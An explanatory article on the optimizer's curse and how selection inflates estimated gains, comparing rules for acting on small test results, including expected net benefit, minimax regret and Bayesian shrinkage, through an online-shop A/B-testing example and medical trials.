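# The optimizer's curse and why small estimated gains should not justify action

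## How choosing the best-looking option inflates its estimated gain

When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it turns out, on average, to be worth less than the estimate. This statistical effect, called the optimizer's curse, occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions. It occurs because an option is more likely to look best if its value has been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts did not understand it well.

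Estimated gains can be inflated even when options do not compete. If a company considers proposals one at a time and adopts every one with a positive estimated gain, its estimates for the adopted proposals will tend to be too high. The error matters little when the estimated gain is large, but a small estimated gain may be almost entirely luck. Anyone who runs product tests, medical trials or investment reviews therefore has to decide how large an estimated gain must be to justify a change.

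### Terms and an example

Suppose about 30 in every 1,000 visitors to an online shop place an order. The shop's current checkout page is the default, which stays in place if nobody acts. A designer proposes a new page, and the shop shows it to a random half of its visitors for a few weeks. The shop measures the result in extra orders per 1,000 visitors compared with the default.

Nobody observes the new page's true effect, θ. The shop sees only an estimate, x, which equals θ plus an error. The standard deviation of this error (its typical size) is the noise, σ. With about 58,000 visitors on each version, σ is about 1 order per 1,000 visitors.

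The shop also knows something before the test starts, because it has tried other pages. The prior is the distribution of true effects among proposed changes of this kind, with mean μ and spread τ. Suppose it is a normal (bell-shaped) curve, most proposals make little difference, and the average one is slightly worse than the default. A negative average is reasonable to expect because, as Rasmusen (1992) points out in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, an established practice was usually chosen over earlier alternatives, so a new one drawn at random will tend to be worse.

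| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | θ | how much better or worse a change really is than the default, before the cost of making it | unknown |
| Estimate | x | the measured or calculated effect: θ plus noise | the test result |
| Noise | σ | standard deviation of the error in an estimate | 1 |
| Prior | mean μ, spread τ | distribution of true effects among proposed changes | μ = −0.1, τ = 0.5 |
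| Shrinkage factor | w = τ²/(τ² + σ²) | the weight an estimate keeps in combination with the prior | 0.2 |
| Posterior mean | wx + (1 − w)μ | the expected true effect, given both estimate and prior | 0.2x − 0.08 |
| Cost of acting | c | what making the change costs, in the same units as the gain | 0.1 |
| Bar | none | the smallest estimate at which a rule accepts a change | depends on the rule |
| Overstatement | x − θ | the estimated gain of a chosen change minus its true effect | see below |

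### Three options worth nothing

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's opening example, in which three options all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. One round might give estimates of −0.6, 0.2 and 1.1. The analyst picks the third option, expecting a gain of 1.1, but gains nothing.

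Over many rounds, each of the three estimates averages zero, as an unbiased estimate should, but the highest in each round averages 0.85. The other two average about −0.42 each, which offsets the overstatement, but the analyst has discarded those options and nobody will ever compare their estimates with results. The overstatement is 85% of the noise at any scale.

The average overstatement grows with the number of options, but each added option increases it by less. With two worthless options it is 0.56 times the noise, with four it is 1.03 times and with ten it is 1.54 times. For 30 options it is around twice the noise, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, as quoted by the blogger lukeprog in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

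The general proof is short. Write x₁ and θ₁ for the estimate and the true effect of the option the analyst chooses, and x₂ and θ₂ for those of the option that is truly best. Then

x₁ − θ₁ ≥ x₁ − θ₂ ≥ x₂ − θ₂

The left-hand step holds because no option has a higher true effect than θ₂. The right-hand step holds because the analyst chose the highest estimate, so x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The truly best option is the same in every repetition, so over many repetitions its errors cancel and x₂ − θ₂ averages zero. The overstatement, x₁ − θ₁, therefore averages at least zero, and it averages more than zero if chance errors sometimes make another option look best.

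The argument doesn't require errors to be normally distributed or independent, but shared errors do reduce the overstatement. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be estimated too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner looks too good on average. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the overstatement averages zero. Several plans for the same oil field might share errors in this way, since they all rest on one guess about how much oil is there.

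The overstatement is worst when the options have identical true values, because luck alone then determines which one looks best. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, where Δ is the gap between neighbouring values. The overstatement figures they printed in 2006 were wrong. In a published correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the error to their simulation model and replaced the whole column of figures.

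| Separation Δ | Overstatement, corrected | Overstatement, as first printed | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The optimizer's curse fades as the real differences between options grow, but slowly. At a separation of 1.0, where the best option beats the next by as much as the noise, the analyst picks correctly 73% of the time and still overstates the gain by 0.54. The figure before correction was 0.22, which understated the problem by more than half.

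### One proposal is enough

Now drop the rivals. The shop tests a single new page that in truth makes no difference, and adopts it if the estimate is above zero. Half the time the estimate is negative and the page goes in the bin. The other half of the time the shop records a gain, and the average of those recorded gains is the average of the upper half of a normal curve:

σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

So worthless changes that are adopted have an average recorded gain of 0.8 orders per 1,000 visitors, nearly as much as the best of three worthless options. Combining the two kinds of selection inflates the gain further. If the shop tests three worthless pages and adopts the best one only if its estimate is positive, it will adopt a page seven times in eight (if the errors are independent), with an average recorded gain of about 1.01σ.

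Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, named the single-proposal version. "Satisficing" is an economist's word for accepting whatever is good enough, and Marks argues that any uncertain prospect accepted because its estimate passes a positive threshold will tend to be overvalued. Raising the threshold keeps out more worthless changes but makes the ones that pass look better. If the shop requires an estimate of at least 1σ, 16% of worthless pages pass, with an average estimated gain of 1.53σ. At 2σ, about 2% pass, with an average of 2.37σ.

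The inflation is greatest for small gains. The next table repeats the calculation for changes with different true effects, assuming the shop adopts every change with a positive estimate. All values are in units of the noise.

| True effect | Chance of adoption | Average recorded gain if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 0.64 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 |
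| 2 | 98% | 2.06 |

A change with a true effect of twice the noise almost always passes, so selection inflates its recorded gain by only about 3% on average. A change worth a tenth of the noise passes mainly when noise raises its estimate, so its recorded gain averages more than eight times the true one. Recorded gains also make it hard to tell a harmful change, a useless one and a slightly helpful one apart, because all three average between 0.6 and 0.9 times the noise.

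Rasmusen explains the mechanism as regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high measurement to come out lower when repeated. A high estimate can come from a high true effect or a lucky error, and usually it is some of each. Only the true effect carries over to a second test. Suppose the shop's new page scores +2. The shop's proposals rarely have true effects much beyond 0.5 in either direction, so most of that 2 is probably luck, and the posterior mean is only 0.2 × 2 − 0.08 = 0.32. If the shop retested many pages that scored +2, their new scores would also average 0.32. Pages with unusually low scores would tend to score higher on a retest, but the shop has rejected them and never finds out.

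This is why analysts often use one set of data to choose a change and a separate, held-out set only to measure its effect. The held-out estimate of an adopted change is unbiased as long as it comes from real outcomes. Splitting the data may not help when analysts instead use a predictive model to fill in outcomes that nobody observed. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) ran a simulation of placing refugees in cities, in which no policy could beat random placement. The standard model-based method still estimated employment gains of around 60%.

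### Where the idea came from

The oldest relative of the optimizer's curse is the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for the same oil tract, the one that overestimates its value the most tends to win. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described this problem for the petroleum industry in a 1971 paper, which *The Optimizer's Curse* cites. The optimizer's curse can arise without competing bidders, when a single manager ranks a list of projects and picks the one that looks best.

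In corporate finance, Brown published a two-page note in 1974 on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects. Rasmusen credits Brown and, a few years later, Smidt with noticing that the estimates for adopted projects will look too optimistic because firms reject projects with low estimates. In 1984 Harrison and March called the difference between what a decision-maker expected and what happened "postdecision surprise", a term Smith and Winkler later used.

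The statistician Andrew Gelman reached the same result independently. *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu 2005, published in a statistics journal in 2007) describes two methods of teaching mathematics, where each school district will use whichever works better locally. Picking the method with the higher estimated score in each district is straightforward, but adding up those winning scores to predict the national result gives a figure that is too high.

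### An inflated estimate and a wrong decision

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, also pointed out that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic, but the decision may still be perfectly good. Discussions of the subject often blur this distinction. With three options truly worth zero, the analyst overstates the gain by 0.85 but loses nothing by choosing one of them, because no better option existed.

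Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, keep the two apart with the help of regret, which is how much the decision-maker loses by not having chosen the truly best option. In the notation of the proof above, regret is θ₂ − θ₁, and

(x₁ − θ₁) − (x₁ − θ₂) = θ₂ − θ₁

The first bracket is the overstatement. The second is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option, whether or not the analyst chose that option. For Smith and Winkler's three options at a separation of 1.0, the overstatement is 0.54. The chosen option is worth about 0.68 on average and the best one is worth 1.0, so regret is 0.32. The second bracket therefore averages 0.54 − 0.32 = 0.22, which is the number Smith and Winkler first printed. In their original simulation, they seem to have compared the winner's estimate with the best option's true value instead of the winner's own.

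Correcting the estimates can therefore make them more accurate without improving the decision, because subtracting a similar amount from every estimate leaves their ranking unchanged. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, several correction methods estimated the winner's value more accurately when the treatments differed little or not at all, but picking the treatment with the highest uncorrected average kept regret lowest.

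Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a poor rule when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes. Their true effects had a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars. With noise of 50 for every programme, the top estimate was about 25% too high, but the evaluator still picked the best programme slightly more than half the time. When half the programmes were given four times as much noise but were no better on average, one of these speculative programmes had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but usually wasn't the best. Ignoring the speculative programmes and funding the best-looking of the others saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the highest estimate overall.

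A choice between a change and the default is lopsided in the same way, because keeping the default has an effect of exactly zero, while the effect of the change is known only from a noisy estimate. Whether this leads to wrong decisions depends on how good the proposals tend to be and how much money or effort a change takes. If the average proposal is as good as the default (μ = 0) and changes take no money or effort, a positive estimate x gives a posterior mean wx that is smaller but still positive. The shop would then be right to act on any positive result, however inflated. If proposals tend to be slightly worse than what they replace, or if each change takes some money or effort, then for some positive estimates the shop should expect the change to leave it worse off.

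With the numbers assumed for the shop, adopting every page with a positive estimate means adopting 46 of every 100 proposals. The adopted pages have an average estimated gain of 0.86 orders per 1,000 visitors, but their true average gain is 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 that each change costs. The shop nearly breaks even because some good changes offset a large number of useless or harmful ones, and it cannot tell from any single result which kind it has. If a page tests at +0.3, that estimate is probably too high, but knowing this does not tell the shop whether an estimate this small justifies switching.

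## The case for acting on any positive expected gain

On one view, a decision-maker should act whenever the expected gain is positive, however small. Health economists have developed this view most fully. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. Net benefit is the monetary value of a treatment's health gain minus its extra cost. For the shop, the expected net benefit of a new page is the posterior mean minus the cost of acting, and Claxton's rule is to switch whenever this is above zero.

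An estimate is conventionally called statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if the true effect were zero. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post on Claxton's paper, gives the reasons for ignoring this test. Patients have to receive one treatment or the other, so a health service can't suspend judgement as a scientist can. If it keeps the old treatment because the new one's advantage is not significant, patients lose that expected advantage. Wrongly keeping the old treatment does as much damage as wrongly adopting the new one, so it doesn't matter which is current practice.

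The test also guards against a mistake that is fairly harmless if switching is free. A 5% limit on false alarms controls how often people switch when there is no difference between the options, but *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* points out that the choice has no consequence in that case.

In *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, Dakin and Wordsworth use a Scottish trial of treatments for unexplained infertility to show how ignoring a non-significant gain can change a recommendation. Insemination led to six more live births per 100 women than doing nothing, with a p-value of 0.09, just short of significance. Under an older convention, analysts would have treated the difference as zero and recommended doing nothing because it was cheaper. But insemination cost about £5,600 per extra birth, and surveys put the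 value of a birth at £10,000 or more. Even at £10,000, treatment was worth roughly £260 more per woman than it cost.

Claxton used uncertainty to answer a separate question, whether to pay for more evidence. Dakin and Wordsworth calculated that removing all doubt about insemination would be worth £11.4 million to British patients over ten years, if each birth is valued at £10,000. A research programme can be worthwhile only if it costs less than that. In the meantime, couples should get the treatment that looks better.

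Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Decision curve analysis* with the example of a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses to the station. Past journeys suggest a 70% chance of arriving on time with the first bus and 67% with the second, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The statistician should still take the first bus, even if the gap were only half a percentage point. Timing more journeys would help only with later trips.

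Their medical example, also invented, concerns a model that predicts which men need a prostate biopsy. In a study of 600 patients, the model spares 9 in every 100 a biopsy, after allowing for the cancers it would miss. This assumes that patients would want a biopsy if their risk of aggressive cancer were 10% or more. The p-value is 0.058, and a study would need four or five times as many patients to have a reasonable chance of reaching significance. If patients would want a biopsy at a 5% risk, even 250,000 participants would probably not be enough. Doctors who insisted on significance would go on doing unnecessary biopsies for years, or indefinitely.

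### What a bar costs

We can calculate the loss for the shop. Suppose it now tests bolder redesigns, whose true effects have a spread of τ = 1. It runs each test on a quarter of the usual traffic, which doubles the noise to σ = 2. The redesigns are as likely to help as to harm (μ = 0) and cost nothing to implement (c = 0). The shrinkage factor is still 0.2, and any redesign with a positive estimate has a positive expected gain.

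Over many proposals, the estimates have a standard deviation of s, where s² = τ² + σ². Here s is about 2.24. If the shop adopts every page with an estimate above a bar k, its average gain per proposal is

w · s · φ(k/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The formula has two parts. Counting every rejected page as zero, the estimates above the bar average s · φ(k/s) per proposal, and only the fraction w of each estimate is real on average.

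| Bar | Proposals adopted | Average true gain per proposal | Share of value forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.178 | none |
| 1 (0.5σ) | 33% | 0.161 | 10% |
| 2 (1σ) | 19% | 0.120 | 33% |
| 3.92 (1.96σ) | 4% | 0.038 | 78% |

If the shop waits for significance, it gives up about 78% of what it could have gained from the same tests. With a bar of 1, it gives up only 10%, because the pages it rejects had small expected gains. The calculation is therefore a strong objection to a bar as high as the conventional one, but only a weak objection to a low bar.

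If the shop acts on every positive estimate, about 35% of the pages it adopts are truly worse than the default. For each proposal tested, these pages lose 0.11 orders per 1,000 visitors, while the better pages add 0.29. The high bar prevents nearly all of the loss but also most of the gain.

The high bar also does not correct the inflation that the optimizer's curse produces. With no bar, the adopted pages have an average estimated gain of 1.78 and an average true gain of 0.36. With a bar of 3.92, the averages are 4.82 and 0.96. In both cases the estimates are on average five times the true gains, and multiplying them by 0.2 corrects the sales forecast.

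Gelman (2024) makes a similar comparison in dollars in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*. A company can adopt an innovation for $10,000. Before testing it, the company expects no benefit on average, with a spread of $100,000. If the noise in the test is also $100,000, the expected benefit covers the cost once the estimate passes $20,000. Requiring an estimate of twice the noise would raise that threshold to $200,000. In the symbols of the shop example, Gelman's threshold is c/w, so it is zero when the change is free, however noisy the test.

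Gelman also worked out that a significance threshold would be the right rule only for someone who cared just about being correct on whether the change helps, and who valued a gain of a billion dollars no more than a gain of 50 cents.

### Choosing without a prior

The calculation above requires knowing the prior, which many decision-makers would struggle to specify. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends minimax regret, a method that doesn't need a prior. For each possible true effect, a decision rule's expected regret is the probability that it chooses the worse option times the loss from doing so. The minimax-regret rule is the one whose largest expected regret across all possible true effects is smallest.

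Manski prefers it to hypothesis tests for reasons he and Tetenov gave in earlier work. Medical trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better, and nothing in the theory of testing justifies those numbers or the gap between them. The tests also ignore how much patients lose from each kind of error. And the standard theory covers only a choice between two treatments, though doctors often have several.

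The shop's choice shows how unevenly a test can guard against the two kinds of error. If the shop adopts every page with a positive estimate, its expected loss is greatest when the true effect is about 0.75σ in either direction. It then chooses wrongly 23% of the time and loses 0.17σ on average. If it requires an estimate above 1.96σ, the worst expected loss from harmful pages falls below 0.01σ, but the worst expected loss from missed improvements rises to 1.03σ, about six times as large as before. That worst case occurs with pages whose true effect is about 1.65σ, which the shop would turn down 62% of the time.

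Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, states that the exact minimax-regret rule for two treatments is to choose the one with the higher average outcome in the sample, however small the difference, and to toss a coin if they tie. The result assumes outcomes that are either successes or failures, a sample split evenly between the treatments, and no prior information about which is better. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, report the same rule for normally distributed noise in an evenly split trial of any fixed size, as long as the possible effects and variances have known limits.

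Some of these conditions matter more than they seem to. If researchers assign each patient by tossing a coin, the groups can end up uneven, and Stoye's general formula then gives weight to group size. If three of three patients recover on one treatment and six of seven on the other, the minimax-regret choice is the second treatment, despite its lower success rate. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, found that picking the treatment with the higher average comes close to minimax regret in many cases, but can be far from it in small samples and under certain designs.

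The trial's participants also have to resemble the people who will get the treatment. A small unrepresented group doesn't change the rule. But if a trial of volunteers leaves half of the eventual patients unrepresented, and 60% recover on the new treatment against 50% on the old, a doctor following the 2007 formula would give the new one with a probability of only 55%. Adding volunteers would not reduce the worst-case regret. The best rule also depends on the planner's aim. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, studied planners who care about a quantile of outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. When the planner already knows that quantile for untreated people, the best rule can be never to treat, or always to treat, regardless of the trial's results.

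Kawato and Sakaguchi mainly study how long to test before acting. The drawback of testing is that half of the participants get the worse option while it lasts. In the simplest version of their model, with two options and a fixed population, testing on more than a third of the population is worse than stopping at a third, regardless of the size of the effect or the noise.

### Keeping the default is also a choice

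Claxton's supporters argue that someone who keeps the default has chosen it, and is responsible for the result just as someone who switches is. People who want a high bar for switching often think of it as caution. On the supporters' view, demanding proof only for the new option is status quo bias, a preference for an option just because it is already in place.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a check for this bias. Under the test, someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease some quantity must explain why its present level is about the best one. A shop might refuse both to raise and to lower its minimum order for free delivery because it lacks significant evidence for either change. It would fail the test unless it could explain why the current minimum is close to ideal.

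Suppose the redesign had gone live first and a designer now proposed the old page. The test data would be the same with the sign reversed, but a shop with a bar of 3.92 would keep the redesign unless the old page beat it by that much. For any estimate between −3.92 and +3.92, the shop keeps whichever page came first. In the worked example, 92% of estimates fall in that range, so the tests would rarely change which page the shop uses.

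The reversal test can have good answers. Bostrom and Ord accepted that the costs or risks of a transition might justify keeping the status quo. There is also more reason to keep a default that beat earlier alternatives, as Rasmusen described, than one that arose by accident. But the prior should already reflect that reason, so it doesn't justify a further threshold for action.

### What the argument assumes

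Claxton's rule applies to the expected gain, not the estimate. With the shop's original numbers, the page that tested at +0.3 has a posterior mean of −0.02, so Claxton's rule would reject it even if switching were free. A shop using the sample-mean rule would adopt it, because minimax regret does not take into account the shop's record with earlier pages. The two arguments lead to the same decisions on the bolder redesigns only because those redesigns are, on average, as good as the default.

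Advice to act on whatever tests better therefore depends on a belief about proposals. *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)*, a blog post by someone who had run many website tests, recommends keeping the better-looking version without worrying about significance. Its stated reasons are that most ideas for a website are good and that a mistake means little more than a button in the wrong colour. The first is a factual claim about μ and the second is one about c, and either could be false at another company.

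The argument also assumes that decision-makers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. According to *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca*, a risk-neutral decision-maker uses uncertainty only to decide about research, while a risk-averse one may also wait for more data before changing established practice. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, is officially risk-neutral. But Ades, Pedder and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment recommendations based on Network Meta-Analysis*, found that its committees and manual depart from this position inconsistently.

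Ades and colleagues suggest a more systematic form of caution. They subtract a treatment's expected loss from its expected gain and recommend the treatment only if the result is positive. The expected loss is the average shortfall from adopting the treatment, counting cases where it is truly better as zero. In ten reviews behind NICE guidelines, this rule removed between zero and three of the treatments that a risk-neutral committee would have recommended. For the bolder redesigns, the same method gives a bar of about 1.2, or 0.6 times the noise, and forfeits 14% of the value. This kind of risk aversion supports a bar less than a third as high as the conventional one.

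The objection that health economists take most seriously is that switching treatments can be expensive and hard to undo. Dakin and Wordsworth accept that inference is irrelevant, but they cite 2007 work by Eckermann and Willan to add that a health service may have to decide about adoption and research together because of the cost of adopting a treatment or later reversing the decision. Their example is a trial of a steroid nasal spray in 217 children with glue ear, a build-up of fluid behind the eardrum. The spray cost £347 per extra child cured, so its expected net benefit is positive if a cure is worth £1,000. Yet the probability that it raised the chance of a cure was 65% at best, and when the analysts measured health by quality of life instead of cures, the children on the spray did slightly worse. Dakin and Wordsworth think it might be right to use such a drug only within further research,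 if the research is worth more than it costs.

Claxton later worked on this exception too, with Palmer, Griffin and others. Their 2012 report, *Informing a decision framework*, addressed when NICE should recommend a treatment only alongside a planned programme of research.

Vickers and colleagues are warier of waiting. They note that calls for further research have delayed limits on tobacco and pollution, and a doctor with a patient in the room has to decide about a biopsy that day. Waiting is easier to defend when someone has calculated the harm it would do. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives an example in which two years of research on a new treatment would save later patients 435.5 years of healthy life by making a wrong choice less likely. Patients would lose 127.4 years because of the delay, leaving a net gain of 308.1 years from waiting. That result depends on 5,000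 patients still being able to benefit when the results arrive. With fewer than about 1,500, it would be better to act at once.

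## The case for shrinking estimates before acting on them

To follow Claxton's rule, the shop needs to know a page's expected gain, but a test gives it only an estimate, which selection has probably inflated. The usual statistical remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate part of the way towards the average result of similar changes. Applying Claxton's rule to the shrunken estimate gives a formula for the smallest estimated gain that justifies acting.

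### Deriving the bar

Assume that the prior and the noise are both normal. When a test gives an estimate x, Bayes' rule weights each possible true effect θ by the product of two numbers: how common θ is among proposals, and how likely a page with that true effect would be to test at x. With normal curves, the product is greatest where

(θ − μ)/τ² = (x − θ)/σ²

Solving for θ gives

θ = wx + (1 − w)μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

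The product of two normal curves is another normal curve, and the peak of a normal curve is also its mean, so this is the posterior mean. The shop should act when it exceeds c. Rearranged as a condition on the estimate, that becomes

x > c(1 + σ²/τ²) − μσ²/τ²

The first term is Gelman's threshold, c/w, written out in full. The second term adjusts for the record of similar proposals and raises the bar if they tend to be worse than the default. With the shop's original numbers (μ = −0.1, τ = 0.5, σ = 1), the bar is 0.4 for a free change and 0.9 for one that costs 0.1, so a page that tests at +0.3 falls short of both.

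In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) derive the zero-cost version for tests at Netflix. They also prove that, for any prior, acting on the posterior mean is equivalent to using some p-value cutoff. A company can therefore keep its existing testing software and change only the cutoff, although the right cutoff depends on the size of the test.

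### When shrinkage changes no decision

Both terms of the bar are zero if the average proposal is exactly as good as the default and changes are free, as with the bolder redesigns in the previous section (μ = 0, τ = 1, σ = 2). Shrinkage then corrects the sales forecast but doesn't change the shop's decisions. Sudijono and colleagues note that the best p-value cutoff in this case is 0.5.

A small positive estimate stays positive when it is shrunk towards zero, so shrinkage alone doesn't rule out acting on small gains. It can rule them out only if the average proposal is harmful or acting has some drawback of its own. This is easy to miss because shrinkage is the standard correction for inflated estimates, and small estimates are the most inflated.

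The adjustment can also favor a new page that tested worse than the default. If the average new page were 0.1 better than the default, with τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the bar for a free change would be −0.4, so the shop should adopt pages that tested less than 0.4 worse than its current one. Anyone who recommends acting on positive results because most ideas are good should also accept acting on some slightly negative results.

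The formula assumes a normal prior. With a lopsided prior, an estimate may have to clear a bar above zero even when the average proposal is neutral and free. Suppose nine in ten redesigns lower orders by 0.1 per 1,000 visitors and the tenth raises them by 0.9, so the average effect is zero. A test result of 0.4 is halfway between the two true effects and equally likely from either type, so the odds that the redesign is harmful stay at nine to one and the expected gain stays at zero. A lower result makes harm more likely and the expected gain negative, so a redesign is worth adopting only if its result is above 0.4.

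### Proposals that are worse on average

Suppose the bolder redesigns are on average half an order per 1,000 visitors worse than the default (μ = −0.5), with τ = 1 and σ = 2 as before. A free change must then test above 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 to be worth adopting. If each change costs the equivalent of 0.3 orders per 1,000 visitors, it must test above 0.3 × 5 + 2.0 = 3.5. A page that tests at +1 has a posterior mean of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, so the shop should expect to lose orders by adopting it.

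The next table gives the average result for each proposal tested, counting every rejected page as zero.

| Bar | Proposals adopted | Average gain if changes are free | Average gain if each change costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| 2.0 | 13% | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 3.5 | 4% | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 3.92 (1.96σ) | 2% | 0.013 | 0.006 |

If the shop acts on every positive estimate, it loses 0.03 per proposal, so it would do better to stop testing and leave its page alone. With a bar of 2.0, it earns 0.03 per proposal. Using the conventional significance bar of 3.92 is also better here than having no bar, although the shop lost 78% of the value with it when the redesigns were neutral on average. When each change costs 0.3, the shop earns about 92% as much with the significance bar as with the best one.

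The conventional p-value cutoff of 0.05 can be right, but only for particular combinations of prior and cost. Sudijono and colleagues calculated the best cutoff for one Netflix programme, assuming 5 million users in a test. If changes cost nothing to implement, it was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. A cutoff of 0.05 became right only when implementing a change cost about nine times the size of the average proposal's effect. They estimated this as roughly a year's work for several engineers or data scientists, which they thought realistic for some ideas. If changes were free, the company would have to weight losses about 60 times as heavily as gains to justify the same cutoff.

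The bar also depends on the size of the test. If the shop tests each redesign on its usual traffic, which is four times as much as before, the noise falls to σ = 1. The two bars fall to 0.5 and 1.1, and the average gain from a free change rises from 0.03 to 0.10 per proposal. Sudijono and colleagues point out that a team that wants its own idea to pass has an incentive to ask for a large test, even if the company would do better to spread its users over many ideas.

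Whether the shop should spread its traffic over several tests depends partly on the cost of acting. It could use the same traffic for four tests with σ = 2 or one test with σ = 1. If changes are free and the shop has plenty of ideas, it earns 0.12 in total from four noisy tests with a bar of 2.0 and 0.10 from the single precise test. If each change costs 0.3, it earns 0.03 at best from the four tests and 0.05 from the single test. After a noisy test, the shop can expect to recover the cost of a change only if the measured gain is very large, and few pages show a gain that large.

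### Rival options with unequal noise

Suppose the shop has two pages whose true effects come from a prior with mean 0 and spread 1. The first tests at 3 with noise of 1, and the second tests at 5 with noise of 3. The shrinkage factors are 0.5 and 0.1, so the posterior means are 1.5 and 0.5. The first page is the better choice despite its lower estimate. The second would have to test above 15 to overtake it.

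The speculative charities in titotal's simulation topped the ranking because nobody had made this adjustment.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's article, gives short proofs that choosing by posterior mean removes the optimizer's curse and improves decisions. Across all cases where the tests give the same results, the shop chooses the same page, and that page's average true effect is, by definition, its posterior mean. So the forecast is right on average for each set of results, and therefore overall. Any other rule would sometimes pick a page with a lower posterior mean and never one with a higher, so it can't do better on average.

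Both proofs assume that the shop's prior matches the real distribution of true effects. Without that assumption there is no guarantee of either result.

### Whether the number of options matters

The formula for the posterior mean does not contain the number of options, so a shop choosing from ten pages uses the same formula to correct its winner as a shop choosing from three, even though the winner's overstatement grows with more options.

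In 1994, the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that a posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the option in advance or after seeing the results (quoted in Senn, 2008, *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*). Classical statistics, however, requires an adjustment for the selection. Dawid found nothing illogical in the Bayesian answer, but he thought many people would dislike it and suggested that they closely examine the kind of prior that leads to it.

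Senn checked the result with a simulation that had a prior mean of zero and, as in the bolder redesigns, a spread of τ = 1 and noise of σ = 2. Each of 1,000 runs generated ten true effects and ten estimates. Senn recorded a random option in half of the runs and the one with the highest estimate in the other half. The winners had higher estimates, but among options with the same estimate, winners and random picks had the same average true effect. The slope of true effect against estimate was 0.20 for the winners and 0.19 for the random picks, and the theoretical slope is 0.2 for both.

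The correction grows with the number of options because the best of a larger set tends to have a higher estimate, and shrinkage removes the same proportion of it. If μ = 0, the best of three bolder redesigns has an average estimate of 1.89, and shrinkage removes 1.51. The best of ten has an average estimate of 3.44, and shrinkage removes 2.75. Subtracting more because ten pages were tested would correct the same error twice.

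Senn (2013) explained in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* why the other nine results are irrelevant. Someone who can state the exact mean, spread and shape of the prior knows as much about proposals in general as if they had seen the true effects of thousands of them, so nine noisy tests add almost nothing. This holds even for a vague prior with a very large spread. Senn (2012) wrote in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* that such a prior is uninformative about the effect in question but "infinitely informative" about itself.

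Real shops don't know this much, so the other results matter too. Senn's example is a drug laboratory that finds a promising chemical structure and tests a family of similar compounds. The family's average is unknown, and every compound's result is evidence about it. A shop would be in the same position if it tested ten redesigns based on one idea, such as putting the whole checkout on a single page.

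*Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) derives an exact formula for shrinking the highest of several related estimates. In its example, ten options have true effects with a standard deviation of 1, measured with noise that has a standard deviation of 2. Half of the variance in true effects comes from what the options share. A fairly typical winning estimate is 3.25. Ordinary shrinkage reduces it to 0.65, and accounting for the nine related options it beat reduces it to 0.40, because their lower results suggest that the shared effect is weaker than the winner alone would indicate.

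When the errors are related but the true effects are not, ordinary shrinkage reduces the estimates too much. This can happen if the shop compares ten unrelated pages with a single control group, because chance variation in that group shifts all ten estimates together. In both situations, an analyst using Lu and Deng's model needs no separate correction for selection if the analysis includes all ten results and describes the relationships correctly.

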